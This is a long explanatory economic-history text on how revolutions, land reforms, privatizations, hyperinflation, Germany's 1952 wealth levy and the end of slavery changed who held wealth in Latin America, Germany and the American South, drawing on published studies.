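Better land titles would have solved only part of the problem in Peru. Families could have borrowed against their land or sold it and left, but those who stayed would still have faced the government's low food prices.

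## Revolution and reversal in Mexico, Cuba, Nicaragua and Chile

Mexico's governments struck a similar bargain with their peasants decades before Peru's officers did. They gave villages land that nobody could sell, and the party that controlled the land stayed in power for about seventy years. Cuba's 1959 revolution took almost all of the country's productive property out of private hands, and Nicaragua's 1979 revolution took a large share. In Chile, the armed forces overthrew an elected socialist government in 1973 and reversed many of its expropriations.

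A change of regime can remove old owners, restore them or entrench new ones, and these four countries combined the three differently.

| | Old owners removed | Old owners restored | New elite entrenched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Most large landowners | Hardly any land returned, but some families recovered in business | Generals, politicians and industrialists |
| Cuba | Nearly all owners of land and companies | None by 2025 | Officials and officers, who control companies without owning them |
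| Nicaragua | The Somoza family and its allies, then other large owners | Partly, after 1990 | Sandinista leaders, above all the Ortega family |
| Chile | Large landowners and the owners of many companies | Under a third of the expropriated land, and hundreds of companies | New farm owners and new business groups |

### Mexico's ejidos

Before the revolution of 1910, large estates with resident workers, called haciendas, dominated the Mexican countryside. Under the dictator Porfirio Díaz, their owners had taken millions of hectares from villages. After years of civil war, the winning faction adopted a constitution in 1917 that allowed the government to expropriate the largest estates. The government used this power most heavily in the 1930s, under President Lázaro Cárdenas.

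The land went to ejidos, villages that farmed partly in common and partly in individual plots. Ejidos came to cover about half of Mexico. Dell (2012) explains in *Path dependence in development* that members could keep what they grew but could not sell or rent out their plots, hire workers or use the land as collateral. They depended on a corrupt state bank for credit, and politicians from the ruling party, later known as the PRI, had to countersign many of the village's decisions. The party formed in 1929 and held the presidency until 2000.

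Dell estimated the long-run effects of the Mexican Revolution by comparing municipalities in the same state that had and had not suffered a severe drought between 1906 and 1910. A municipality with half its usual rainfall was about 38 percentage points more likely to rebel than one with normal rainfall. The 1900 census shows no clear differences between the two groups in literacy, farm employment or the share of people living on haciendas, so the drought can be treated as a roughly random influence on which places rebelled.

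Dell estimates that rebellion led the government to turn an extra 22% of a municipality's land into ejidos. Around 2000, incomes in the rebel municipalities were about 30% lower than they would otherwise have been, and the share of people working in agriculture was 20 percentage points higher. The mayor's office also changed parties much less often. Droughts in other periods had no such effects, so dry weather alone probably doesn't explain them.

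Dell thinks that the government used ejidos to pacify rebellious areas and that their restrictions then held back industry and political competition. This is plausible, but the drought comparison tests the effects of rebellion rather than of ejidos. The 95% confidence interval for the extra ejido land runs from almost nothing to 44% of a municipality's area. Like the Peruvian studies, Dell's compares places, so it cannot show how people who left the villages fared.

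There is better evidence that the ban on sales stopped landownership from becoming concentrated again. Sardon (2025) studied a trade shock that consolidated Mexican farmland into larger farms and sharply increased investment in irrigation. Neither happened in areas dominated by ejidos. The ban protected small farmers from being bought out, but it also seems to have held back investment.

Since 1992, ejido members have been able to rent out their plots, and to sell them if a large majority of the ejido agrees to private titles. Twenty years later, only about 2.5% of ejido land had become fully private. The more equal distribution of land has therefore outlasted the strict ban on sales and the rule of the party that imposed it.

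The haciendas were partly the result of a much earlier shock. Disease and famine killed between 70% and 90% of Mexico's Indigenous population in the first century after the Spanish conquest. Sellars and Alix-Garcia, in *Labor Scarcity, Land Tenure, and Historical Legacy*, argue that this let colonists acquire empty land cheaply and gave them a reason to take more land, so that the surviving villagers would have to work for them. To separate the effect of population loss from that of soil or geography, they used tree rings to find places where drought followed by heavy rain had probably worsened an epidemic in the 1570s. A population loss one standard deviation larger raised the share of rural people living on haciendas in 1900 by about 7 percentage points.

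The effect changed over three centuries. It was strongest near railways, which had raised the value of land in the late nineteenth century and encouraged estates to seize more of it. The revolution then reversed the effect, because governments redistributed the most land where haciendas had been strongest. Sellars and Alix-Garcia find that those areas also have more redistributed land in ejidos today, although this result is statistically clear for only one of their two measures of hacienda strength. Because the epidemic helped create the large estates that were later redistributed, it may be part of the reason why some districts have few of them today.

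### Mexico's old families and new rich

Mexico has no survey that follows landowners' grandchildren, as China does. The closest substitute is Nutini, Roberts and Cervantes (1982), a study of the old elite's surviving social circle. *The Historical Development of the Mexican Aristocracy* describes six or seven hundred families with about 200 surnames, most of them living in Mexico City. No law kept these families out of politics, but the revolution's leaders avoided appointing them, and many of the families despised the new government. Perhaps 70% had upper-middle-class incomes, often from medicine, law or engineering, which their grandfathers had practised only as a hobby, if at all. A smaller number were bankers and industrialists.

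The old elite's recovery looks more complete than it was because Nutini and colleagues counted only people who still saw themselves as aristocrats. They acknowledge that other landowning families had lost touch with the group after marrying into the middle class, so the families that fell furthest were the most likely to go uncounted.

Wasserman concludes in *Pesos and Politics* that the less a rich family had depended on land before 1910, the better it survived the revolution. The most powerful family in the northern state of Chihuahua, the Terrazas-Creels, used marriages and its remaining economic resources to form partnerships with the revolutionary elite, according to the publisher's summary of Wasserman (1993), *Persistent Oligarchs*.

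The new elite came mainly from the middle class and the army, and many of its members grew rich in office. Álvaro Obregón, a revolutionary general, gained a near monopoly on exporting his home state's chickpeas to the United States between resigning as war minister in 1917 and becoming president in 1920. Party members also made money from the state bank that lent to ejidos. By about 1980, according to Nutini and colleagues, some of the country's biggest fortunes belonged to former presidents, while the aristocrats were among the least wealthy of the rich. The revolutionaries' descendants had inherited both money and political influence, so the new elite's advantage lasted into at least a second generation, but nobody has measured whether it was growing.

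### Cuba

Cuba removed its old owners more thoroughly. A May 1959 law limited most farms to about 400 hectares, and a second law in 1963 lowered the limit to 67. In 1960 the government nationalized the banks, American companies and most large Cuban businesses, and began turning tenants into owners of their homes. In 1968 it took over more than 50,000 remaining small businesses, including bars and repair shops.

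More than 200,000 people left Cuba in the first four years after the revolution, including a large share of its business owners, managers and doctors. The state confiscated what they left behind. Some rebuilt their fortunes abroad. The Fanjul family lost its Cuban sugar estates and became one of the largest sugar producers in the United States. The Bacardí family had an easier start because it already owned rum distilleries in Puerto Rico and Mexico.

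We can learn little about the typical exile from such famous cases. The emigrants of the 1960s and their children did better on average than Cubans who arrived later, which fits the two-layer model, since they brought education and business experience. But they also received generous American refugee aid, and those who left early may have been unusually enterprising or well connected. American censuses don't record what families owned in Cuba before the revolution, so researchers can't use them to separate the heirs of expropriated owners from the children of clerks and teachers.

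No restitution had taken place by 2025. The United States has certified almost 6,000 claims by its own citizens and companies, worth about $1.9 billion before interest, but these exclude most exiles, who were Cuban citizens when they lost their property.

Control of Cuba's economy has shifted towards the army. By the early 2020s the military holding company GAESA ran many of the country's hotels, the shops that sold imported goods for foreign currency and much of the remittance business. General Luis Alberto Rodríguez López-Calleja, a former son-in-law of Raúl Castro, headed it until his death in 2022. Family ties clearly helped at the top, but a general who runs a state hotel chain cannot leave it to his children. Privatization could change that quickly, as it did in Russia.

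There is too little data on Cuban wealth to say much more about this. Cuba does not publish wealth statistics, tax records of the rich or GAESA's accounts, and no good study compares the surnames of its elite before and after 1959. Old advantages may be returning partly through money from relatives abroad, which has paid for many of the small businesses that the government now allows. The early emigrants were disproportionately white and well off, so their relatives on the island probably benefit most.

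### Nicaragua

In July 1979 the Sandinistas, a left-wing guerrilla movement, overthrew the Somoza family, which had ruled Nicaragua since the 1930s. They immediately confiscated the property of the Somozas and their closest associates, including about a fifth of the country's farmland. Under later laws they also expropriated other large estates, at first mainly those that owners had abandoned or left idle. Much of the land went to state farms and cooperatives.

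The Sandinistas unexpectedly lost the election of February 1990. In the two months before they handed over power, they passed laws giving people title to the state-owned houses and land they occupied. These laws gave many poor families security, but they also let officials become owners of confiscated property they had previously only controlled. Sandinista leaders acquired mansions, farms and businesses, a grab that Nicaraguans nicknamed the *piñata*.

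The next president, Violeta Chamorro, returned some property to its former owners and compensated others with government bonds, while letting most small occupants stay. Former owners therefore recovered only part of what they had lost, and disputes lasted for years. The Sandinista leader Daniel Ortega kept a large house that had belonged to the banker Jaime Morales Carazo. Morales had negotiated for the Contras, the rebels who fought the Sandinistas in the 1980s, yet he became Ortega's vice president when Ortega returned to office in 2007.

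Old families had been on both sides from the beginning. During the 1980s one of Violeta Chamorro's sons edited the Sandinistas' official newspaper while another worked with the Contras. Carlos Vilas's *Family Affairs* (1992) and Samuel Stone's *The Heritage of the Conquistadors* (1990) traced such family ties more widely and found members of the traditional elite among both the Sandinistas and their opponents. Vilas argued that these networks softened the revolution's effect on the upper class and helped it regain influence afterwards.

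This family-level evidence is limited. Genealogies of prominent politicians show that some old families stayed important, but not how many lost their prominence. A cousin is also easy to find in almost any government when the upper class is small and has intermarried for centuries. Neither study can show how much wealth the families lost or recovered.

Ortega's family, which did not belong to the old aristocracy, has since gained the most. His wife, Rosario Murillo, became vice president in 2017 and co-president in 2025, and their children have run television channels and held government posts. In 2023 the government stripped more than 300 opponents of their citizenship and moved to seize their property. They included three of Violeta Chamorro's children, one of them the former editor of the Sandinista newspaper. Belonging to an old family had helped the Chamorros through the revolution,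 but it did not protect them from Ortega, whom the revolution had brought to power.

### Chile's estates

Chile's land reform was legal and democratic. Between 1967 and 1973, under the Christian Democrat Eduardo Frei and then the socialist Salvador Allende, it covered some 9 million hectares, according to *Land and human rights in Chile*. By General Augusto Pinochet's coup in September 1973, no estate had more than about 80 hectares of prime land, or the equivalent in poorer land.

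The military government returned part of this land to its former owners. The share was about 28% according to Country Studies' *Rural Land Market Reform* and 30% according to Food First's *Agrarian Reform and Counter-Reform in Chile*. Food First, an advocacy institute, counts 1,512 estates returned whole. Other former owners could apply for the equivalent of about 80 irrigated hectares, and Food First claims they always received the best land. If so, owners recovered a larger share of the land's value than of its area.

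Bellisario (2013) concludes that new owners still received more of the land than the old ones. The government divided some of their share into family farms and auctioned the rest. In 1978 it also abolished the limit on landholdings and let companies own farmland. Unlike Mexico's reform, which kept land out of the market for most of a century, Chile's broke up the haciendas and then put much of their land up for sale.

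Surnames offer some evidence on what happened to the landowning families. *Surnames and Social Rank* (Álvarez, Bro and Jaramillo-Echeverri, 2021) found that Chile's colonial landed elite has moved towards the average more slowly than Colombia's. In both countries, surnames of the late nineteenth-century elite are still clearly overrepresented at the top. Gregory Clark also found, according to a review in Inside Story, that the surnames of Chile's landowners in the 1850s are still unusually common in high-earning occupations.

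The studies show that losing the haciendas was not enough to push Chile's old elite down to the average, at least in occupation and social rank. They do not show that expropriation made no difference, even though Chile took far more land from its large owners than Colombia did. These families might hold even higher positions today if they had kept their estates, and a surname that was common among landowners in 1850 also covers relatives who had no land to lose in 1967.

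### Chile's privatized companies

Allende also nationalized industry. State companies' share of the economy rose from 14% in 1965 to 39% in 1973. After the coup, Pinochet's government immediately handed back 338 companies that were still being nationalized. It then sold 387 others in two waves, one in the later 1970s and one after the severe economic crisis of 1982–83. The regime promised that the sales would make Chile "a country of owners".

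The two waves of privatization helped different people. Aldunate, González and colleagues (2020), in *Privatization and business groups*, tracked which of 79 large listed companies, 50 of them privatized, joined business groups (sets of firms under one controlling shareholder) from 1960 to 2005. Companies sold before the crisis were more likely than companies that had never been privatized to end up in old groups. Privatized companies overall were 32 to 37 percentage points more likely to join new groups. The difference was larger for those sold after the crisis, though the sample is too small to be sure of this. The likely reason is that the crisis had left the traditional business families short of money just as the state was selling again. Who could pay at the time of sale mattered a great deal, as it did in Russia's loans-for-shares auctions.

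Political connections mattered too. In *The Privatization Origins of Political Corporations*, Urzúa, Gonzalez and Prem (2020) compared the sale price of each of the same 50 privatized companies with its book value, the company's worth according to its own accounts, and checked whether its buyers and directors had worked for the regime. They then used a sorting algorithm to identify 22 companies that had mostly been sold cheaply to connected buyers, including the mining company SQM, which went to Pinochet's son-in-law. Before their sale, these 22 were smaller than the other 28 but had similar profitability and debt.

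In October 1988 Pinochet unexpectedly lost a referendum on staying in power. The next day, the shares of the connected companies fell by about 7.5 percentage points relative to the others, which suggests investors expected these companies to lose favours. Over the remaining months of the dictatorship, the connected companies were 30 percentage points more likely to have loans from the main state bank.

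The companies adapted well to democracy. Early on, they were 25 percentage points more likely than other privatized companies to have a politician from Pinochet's regime on the board. By 2005 they had replaced these directors, and were 40 points more likely to have a politician from the coalition that had opposed him. Between 2005 and 2013 they were 31 points more likely to make legal campaign donations. The 19-point gap in illegal donations could be due to chance. Their directors were more likely to appear in the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, although using such companies is often legal.

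These differences are large, but they come from only 50 companies. The other 337 that the state sold were mostly small and published no accounts. Urzúa and colleagues cannot rule out that connected buyers chose companies that were already suited to political influence, in which case the sales preserved a political advantage rather than creating one. But they found that having regime officials on the board before the sale did not explain the later loans and offshore links, which the buyers' own connections predicted better.

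The new owners kept their political influence for at least two decades after the regime that had favoured them ended. Whether their wealth compounded is much less clear. During the dictatorship, the connected companies' assets grew faster than those of other privatized companies in the same industry, but partly because smaller companies were catching up. By 1990 the connected companies were no more profitable than the others, and their shareholders had earned no more since privatization. Those who had bought at a discount made much of their gain on the day of the sale.

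## Germany from 1914 to 1952: hyperinflation, war and a wealth levy

Much of the redistribution in Germany came about through changes in prices, whereas most of it in Latin America began with an order to take property from particular owners. Between 1914 and 1952, Germany lost two world wars and went through a hyperinflation, a depression and two changes of currency. West Germany then heavily taxed the wealth that remained. The richest 1% owned close to 50% of all private wealth in 1895 and own about 26% today, according to Albers, Bartels and Schularick's *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895–2021* (2026). Nearly all of the fall took place between 1914 and 1952, and it has lasted for seventy years.

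### How inflation cancels a mortgage

A loan contract fixes how much money the borrower must repay. If prices rise more than the lender expected, that money buys less, and the borrower gains what the lender loses.

*The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German (Hyper-)Inflation* (Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues, 2024) reports that German prices rose by a factor of 2.4 during the First World War and by another factor of 30 between November 1918 and June 1922. By June 1922, 20,000 marks bought what about 280 marks had bought before the war. Hyperinflation followed until November 1923, when a new currency replaced the old one at one new mark to a trillion old marks.

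Many borrowers paid off their loans in worthless paper money. The authorities later reinstated old debts, but only at about 20% of their original value. House prices were about 20% lower in 1927 than in 1913, because of regulation and heavy taxes. Suppose a family owned a house worth 30,000 marks in 1913 and owed 20,000 on it. If the house lost value at the same rate as others, it was worth about 24,000 marks in 1927 and the reinstated debt was about 4,000, so the family's equity had doubled from 10,000 to about 20,000 marks.

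| | 1913 | 1927 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the house | 30,000 | 24,000 |
| Mortgage | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Family's net wealth | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Lender's claim | 20,000 | 4,000 |

The family's wealth doubles even though its house has lost value. A neighbour with the same kind of house but no mortgage loses 6,000 marks. A special tax on house owners was meant to recover part of the windfall. In 1943 the Nazi regime made them pay ten years of it at once.

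### Who gained and who lost

In the 2022 working-paper version of their study, *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895-2018*, Albers, Bartels and Schularick estimated how the war and the inflation changed the value of different kinds of property.

| Asset | Change in value, 1913–27 | Typical owners |
|---|---|---|
| Savings and bonds | −85% | People living on interest, urban savers |
| Businesses and shares | −57% | The urban rich |
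| Houses and other real estate | −20% | Landlords, the middle class |
| Farmland | +15% | Small farmers, large landowners |

Farmland rose in value because food had become more expensive relative to other goods. Whether people gained or lost therefore depended more on whether they lived in town or country than on how rich they were. Small farmers and estate owners gained, while city tenants lost modest savings and factory owners lost heavily. Private wealth fell from about five times national income to half that level, although the war had destroyed little property inside Germany.

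Companies with large debts benefited in the same way as families with mortgages. *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German (Hyper) Inflation* (Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues, 2025) finds that companies that owed more before the inflation saw a larger fall in their interest costs and employed more people than those that owed less. In the 2024 draft, which covers about 700 companies, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio of debts to assets was associated with 7.5% higher employment. Most of the benefit came before the hyperinflation of 1922–23, because the old debts were almost worthless by then.

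These companies gained only relative to others. German shares did very badly during the inflation, but those of indebted companies outperformed the rest by about 10% a year after adjusting for risk. The study does not follow the owners afterwards, so it can't show whether their advantage lasted. Many of the bondholders who lost were presumably well off too, so part of the transfer was between rich people.

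### Separating the causes of the fall

To estimate how much each event contributed, Albers and colleagues recalculated the top 1% share of wealth with one change at a time. They needed the number of households, total private wealth and tax records for the richest. For the inflation, they sorted the wealthy households of 1913 into rural landowners, urban landowners, owners of listed companies, owners of unlisted companies and people living on interest. They assumed that each household held nearly all its wealth in the asset typical of its group. They then applied the price changes to every fortune and to the national total, and calculated the new top share.

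effect of an event = top 1% share with the event − top 1% share without it

For the post-war levy they worked backwards, starting with the fortunes recorded in the 1950s and adding back what the owners owed.

| Period | Observed change in top 1% share | Main estimated causes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1913–27 | −4.4 | Asset prices and hyperinflation −2.4, soldiers' deaths −0.5 |
| 1927–34 | −7.4 | Asset prices −4.9, bankruptcies −2.2 |
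| 1934–52 | −10.7 | Post-war levies −3.0, bombing −2.2, persecution of the Jews −1.0, wartime taxes −1.0, dismantling of factories −0.8 |

These figures come from the working paper. The 2026 version also describes falling share prices after the First World War and during the Depression, and taxation after the Second World War, as the great equalizers.

The Great Depression reduced the top share far more than the hyperinflation did. Between 1927 and 1934 share prices fell by 51%, real estate by 20%, farmland by 9% and bonds by 4%, while savings kept their value. The losses therefore fell mainly on business owners, most of whom were at the top, whereas the hyperinflation had also ruined small savers.

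Population changes had smaller effects on the top 1%'s share of wealth, partly through arithmetic. Refugees from the lost eastern territories made up about 12% of West German households by 1952 and owned very little. Their arrival raised the top share by an estimated 0.8 percentage points without making anyone richer, because the richest 1% of a larger population includes more households. Soldiers' deaths lowered it by roughly the same amount, because fewer new households formed.

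The top 1%'s share of wealth is also a poor measure of what the Nazi regime took from Germany's Jews. The victims lost almost everything, but property that passed from one owner in the top 1% to another would not have changed the share. Albers and colleagues estimate that in 1934 Jewish households in what later became West Germany made up 0.8% of all households and owned 3.1% of private wealth. They assume that about half of this property ended up with other private owners.

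The causes that Albers and colleagues could estimate leave about a fifth of the total fall unexplained. Their method also does not count indirect effects, such as investments that owners did not make because they had to pay the levy.

The estimate of the top wealth share before 1914 is fairly reliable for its time. According to *Data Appendix for Wealth and its distribution in Germany, 1895-2018* (Albers, Bartels and Schularick 2022), Prussian tax officials valued most property at close to market prices, but only about an eighth of households had enough wealth to need assessing. The appendix uses a contemporary official's estimates for everyone else and adds 10% for under-reporting. If the rich hid a larger share of their wealth than other people did, the top share was higher than estimated and its later fall was larger.

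### The levy of 1952

In June 1948 a currency reform cut debts and small savings to a tenth of their old value. As in the 1920s, this favoured homeowners with mortgages. A family with an undamaged house and a shrunken mortgage was now far better off than a family that had lost its home to bombs or fled from the east.

The West German parliament passed the Lastenausgleich, or "equalization of burdens", in August 1952. The law imposed a capital levy, a one-time tax on wealth, of about half of what each household or company had owned in 1948, after debts. Households with less than 25,000 marks had a tax-free allowance of 5,000 marks. The revenue partly compensated refugees and people whose property the war had destroyed. The Social Democrats considered even a 50% levy too mild, according to *133 Fragen von euch* (Grimm 2026).

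Owners paid the levy in quarterly instalments, with interest, until 1979, so nobody had to hand over half of a house or factory. Each year they paid 4% to 6% of the original debt, depending on the type of property. Someone with property worth 100,000 marks in 1948 would have owed 50,000 and paid 2,000 to 3,000 a year, which many owners could cover from rents or profits. The instalments were fixed in marks, so they became easier to pay as prices and incomes rose.

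The levy reduced the top 1% share because most households owned too little to pay it, and only about 1.5 million households and companies did. If everyone had owed the same fraction of their wealth, the shares would not have changed. The estimate of 3 points treats the whole obligation as a debt taken on in 1952, so it measures the immediate effect on paper rather than the burden over the following decades.

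The levy's design also limited how much it changed who was at the top. In Peru and Mexico, landowners lost their estates to other people. West German industrialists became less wealthy but kept their companies, so they could still benefit from the boom of the 1950s and 1960s.

### Why the top share stayed low

The fall in the top 1% share of wealth did not reverse, even though private wealth recovered. According to Albers and colleagues, private wealth rose from about twice national income after the Second World War to six times national income in 2018, more than before 1914. The top 1% share stayed around 24% until reunification in 1990 and reached only 27% by 2018.

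One reason is that the middle class acquired houses. The share of people living in their own homes rose from 27% in 1950 to almost 40% in the 1980s, and the government subsidized both home ownership and saving. Housing wealth roughly doubled relative to national income. When house prices rose by 50% between 2008 and 2018, middle-class families gained enough to keep pace with business owners.

Middle-class German households (those between the middle of the wealth distribution and the top tenth) have also saved about 10% of their disposable income since 1990, while comparable Americans have saved almost nothing. Albers and colleagues calculated that if every group of Germans had saved like its American counterpart, the top 1%'s share of wealth would have been about 6 percentage points higher and the middle class's share almost 8 points lower.

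Continuing taxes may also have helped keep the top share down. Large owners paid instalments on the levy until 1979 and an annual wealth tax until the mid-1990s. But the top share rose by only about 3 percentage points in the 25 years after 1993, which suggests that these taxes were not the main reason it stayed down.

The poorer half of the population did not benefit from the recovery. Its share of total wealth fell from over 5% in 1993 to under 3% in 2018, because it held mostly savings accounts and life insurance rather than houses or stocks. The average household in the top tenth was 50 times as rich as the average one in the bottom half in 1993, and 100 times as rich in 2018. Overall inequality may have eased more recently, as n-tv's *Studie* (2026) reports a study that found a slight decline over the previous fifteen years.

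Researchers also disagree about how large the top share is now. The German Institute for Economic Research puts it at around 35%, well above the 26% in the 2026 paper. Every estimate depends on how researchers adjust for very rich people missing from surveys, and Albers and colleagues chose cautious assumptions. If 35% is right, the top share has fallen by less than a third since 1895, rather than by almost half.

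Reunification gives another measure of how long an effect can last. East Germany's communist government had taken over most businesses and much of the land and housing. In 1993 the average East German household had about a third of the wealth of the average West German one. By 2018 it had about 44%. The relative gap had shrunk from 67% to 56%, which implies a persistence rate of about 0.83 over 25 years. At that pace the gap would take almost a century to halve. In euros, the gap between middle-class households in the West and East grew from about 160,000 in 1993 to 200,000 in 2018, after adjusting for inflation. These figures compare regions, so they also reflect who moved between them.

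### Were wars necessary?

The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that inequality has fallen substantially only through mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague. The economist Thomas Piketty also attributed the twentieth-century fall in inequality mainly to war and the steep taxes that followed. He argued that inequality began to rise again once governments cut those taxes in the 1980s.

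Waldenström disagrees in *Das stille Wirtschaftswunder* ("The quiet economic miracle"). He argues that wealth became more equal mainly because ordinary people acquired homes and pension savings, which have grown from about a quarter of private wealth to three-quarters in a century. The publisher is a foundation for family-owned companies, which have a stake in debates about taxing wealth, but the argument rests on much the same historical data as Piketty's.

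Waldenström finds that, on average across six Western countries, the wealth of the top 1% grew by 0.2% a year between 1910 and 1950, while everyone else's grew by 2.2%. If each group had started with half of all wealth, those rates would have reduced the top share to about 31% in forty years, without the top 1% losing any wealth.

Waldenström's account does not fit Germany before 1950. He acknowledges that wealth in Germany and France shrank across the whole distribution in that period, and shrank most at the top. Home ownership cannot explain the fall either, because it was largely complete when only 27% of West Germans lived in owner-occupied homes. His account fits the later decades much better, when growing middle-class wealth kept the top share from rising again.

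Sweden is stronger evidence for Waldenström's argument because it became much more equal without fighting in either world war or going through hyperinflation. Its top 1% share fell from 54% in 1908 to 17% in 1995, while Germany's fell from 48% in 1908 to 21% in 1969.

But the wars and the Depression affected Sweden too. Share prices fell around the world in the 1930s, and Albers and colleagues point out that many countries raised taxes in response to war. Scheidel notes that Sweden, though neutral, armed itself and raised taxes. Large fortunes grew by only 0.2% a year, or 8% in forty years, which is slow for people who usually earn far more than they spend. Taxes and falling share prices could have slowed the growth of these fortunes without shrinking them.

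Germany's own figures raise a different problem for Scheidel's argument. About a third of the fall in the top share happened between 1927 and 1934, during an economic crisis rather than a war or revolution. The First World War helped cause that crisis, but the direct cause of the fall was a large drop in companies' market value.

### Old fortunes among the new

The stable top share does not show whether the same families stayed rich. To find out, *Where Wealth Comes From* (Tisch, 2025) compares two lists of the richest Germans. Rudolf Martin, a former official of the Prussian interior ministry, used tax statistics to identify over 4,500 people who had more than two million marks in about 1912. *Manager Magazin* listed the 1,032 largest fortunes in 2019. Each list covers roughly the richest 0.01% of the population.

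Of the fortunes on the 2019 list, 82 (about 8%) belong to families who were already on the earlier list. About 10% of the 884 people who had owned more than six million marks have descendants among today's super-rich. If each of them had 20 living descendants in 2019 and ancestry made no difference, only about 0.2% would have a descendant on the list, so the real figure is around fifty times what chance would produce. But nine in ten of these very rich families dropped off the list. Many of them may still be wealthy, since a family could lose most of its relative advantage and remain in the top 1%.

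*Manager Magazin* relies on journalists' estimates, and genealogical records are incomplete, so the true number of links may be higher. A company's age is a less reliable guide to how long its owners have been rich. More than a third of the companies behind today's largest fortunes existed before the First World War, but some were tiny. The shoe retailer Deichmann began as a shoemaker's shop in 1913, and its owners became rich much later.

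Max Planck Forschung's *Das bleibt in der Familie* (2024) gives the size of ten fortunes at both dates, and the table below shows four of them. The growth column uses the same source's estimate that a mark in 1912 bought as much as €6.20 in 2023.

| Fortune | 1913, million marks | 2019, million euros | Approximate growth in purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oetker (baking powder, food) | 1.5 | 7,600 | 800-fold |
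| Robert Bosch (engineering) | 20 | 3,100 | 25-fold |
| Voith (machinery) | 22 | 2,300 | 17-fold |
| Spaten-Franziskaner (brewing) | 92 | 2,200 | 4-fold |

Average wealth in Western countries grew almost tenfold over the past century, according to Waldenström. Relative to that average, the brewing fortune shrank and the other three grew, Oetker's enormously. These four are among the most successful survivors, so they show that a fortune could compound through wars and inflation, but not that old fortunes usually did.

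How well a family's wealth survived probably depended heavily on the kind of property it held. A company that lost 57% of its market value still had its machines, customers and brand, so its value could recover if the owners kept it, while a bond repaid in worthless paper money was a permanent loss. Tisch also finds that marriages connect many of the rich families, which may have helped them protect and pass on their wealth. Some owners profited from arms contracts or bought Jewish property cheaply under the Nazis, so the fortune of a family that stayed rich from 1913 to 2019 can include new gains as well as old wealth.

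### Inflation in Argentina, Brazil and Peru

German debtors gained because their loans were fixed in marks. Brunnermeier and colleagues note that inflation need not help borrowers whose loans are indexed to prices or denominated in foreign currency. Such loans were common in Latin America by the 1980s, when Argentina, Brazil and Peru suffered extreme inflation. At its worst, around 1990, prices rose by about 3,000% a year in Argentina and Brazil and by more than 7,000% in Peru.

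Dollars offered protection, as they did in Russia a few years later, and wealthier Argentines and Peruvians kept them at home or abroad. Brazilian banks offered accounts whose interest roughly kept pace with inflation, but many poor people had no bank account and had to hold cash. If prices rise by 30% a month, a worker who receives a month's wages in advance and spends them evenly over the month can buy about 12% less than if prices were stable, while a customer with an indexed account loses almost nothing.

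The German inflation destroyed savings built up over decades. The Brazilian worker in this example instead loses part of each month's income, and that loss stops when inflation does. Brazil stabilized its prices in 1994, and poverty fell soon afterwards. Some of the harm may have lasted longer, for instance if parents took children out of school to get by, but there is little evidence on how the next generation fared.

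Even the better-off were not entirely safe. Peru froze dollar deposits in 1985. In 1990 Argentina replaced many bank deposits with long-term bonds, and Brazil blocked most large bank balances for eighteen months. These measures could not affect money already held abroad, in places such as Miami or Zurich.

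## The American South: the end of slavery and a land lottery

In the American South, researchers can follow shopkeepers and small farmers, not just the largest old fortunes as in Germany, because the censuses of 1860 and 1870 recorded each household's wealth and later censuses list many of the same families' sons and grandsons. Before the Civil War (1861–65) ended slavery, white Southerners held about half of their wealth in enslaved people. Within the South, the government compensated only owners in Washington, D.C.

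After slavery ended, families that had owned many enslaved people fell behind white families that had been equally rich but had owned few, but most of this gap had closed by 1900. Nearly four million people gained their freedom, and the wealth gap between their descendants and white Americans is still wide more than 150 years later.

### What slaveholders lost

The war and its aftermath made white Southerners poorer at every level of wealth, so the fall in a planter's wealth does not by itself show how much he lost through emancipation. Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The intergenerational effects of a large wealth shock*, compared slaveholders who had been equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in enslaved people. An enslaved person cost about $800 on average. Of two men worth $20,000, one might have owned 18 people and a little land, and the other one person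 and a large farm. Emancipation took roughly $14,400 from the first and $800 from the second.

The table compares each group of slaveholding families with families that had owned one person and had been equally rich in 1860.

| People owned in 1860 | Slaveholders' wealth, 1870 | Sons' wealth score, 1900 | Grandsons' income score, 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | −8% | +1% | +2% |
| 4–5 | −19% | 0% | +2% |
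| 6–8 | −21% | −2% | +2% |
| 9–17 | −33% | −7% | +3% |
| 18 or more | −39% | −12% | −5% |

The sons of the largest slaveholders were still behind in 1900, but the gap was only about a quarter of their fathers'. None of the differences among the grandsons is statistically distinguishable from zero. These figures understate the original loss because the comparison group, owners of one enslaved person, also lost wealth. In the American Economic Association interview *The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War* (2021), Boustan put the extra loss at about 20% for the smallest slaveholders and 50–70% for the largest, compared with similarly wealthy families that held other kinds of property.

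The recovery may be less complete than it looks. The 1900 census did not record wealth, so the sons' score is the typical 1870 wealth of people with the same occupation in the same area. A son who farmed a plantation and one who farmed forty acres nearby could get the same score, which would hide a lasting difference in their property. The score does pick up some real differences in wealth, because Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) applied it to the fathers in an earlier draft of the study and found a similar pattern of losses. The researchers could also link only about a fifth of men from one census to the next, although they reweighted the results to make the sample more representative.

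The draft reported more results for the grandsons, whom it classified by surname. Grandsons of rich men with surnames common among slaveholders were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to have attended high school than other grandsons of equally rich men, at a time when fewer than 10% of Southern men finished it. They were also somewhat more likely to have white-collar jobs.

Living in the South set rich families back for longer than losing enslaved people did. Among the richest 5% of families in 1860, Southerners whose surnames were not associated with slaveholding had about 68% less wealth in 1870 than Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. Their sons were 41% behind on the wealth score in 1900, and their grandsons were 25% behind on the income score in 1940. Southern agriculture had become less productive and the region industrialized slowly, which held back former slaveholders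 and their neighbours alike. Slaveholding families caught up with other rich white Southerners much sooner than either group caught up with the North.

### Who stayed at the top

Wealth became more evenly spread among white Southerners. A household at the 90th percentile owned 14 times as much as the median household in 1860 and 10 times as much in 1870. In the North, the ratio stayed at about 9.

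Many of the richest families remained at the top after the war. *Amnesty Policy and Elite Persistence in the Postbellum South* (Poulos, 2021) cites a study of five Alabama counties in which 43% of the wealthiest planter families of 1860 were still in the local elite in 1870, compared with 47% over the decade before the war. Across the South, turnover among the richest was higher than in the North, but almost half of the richest 5% of property owners in 1870 had already been among the richest in 1860.

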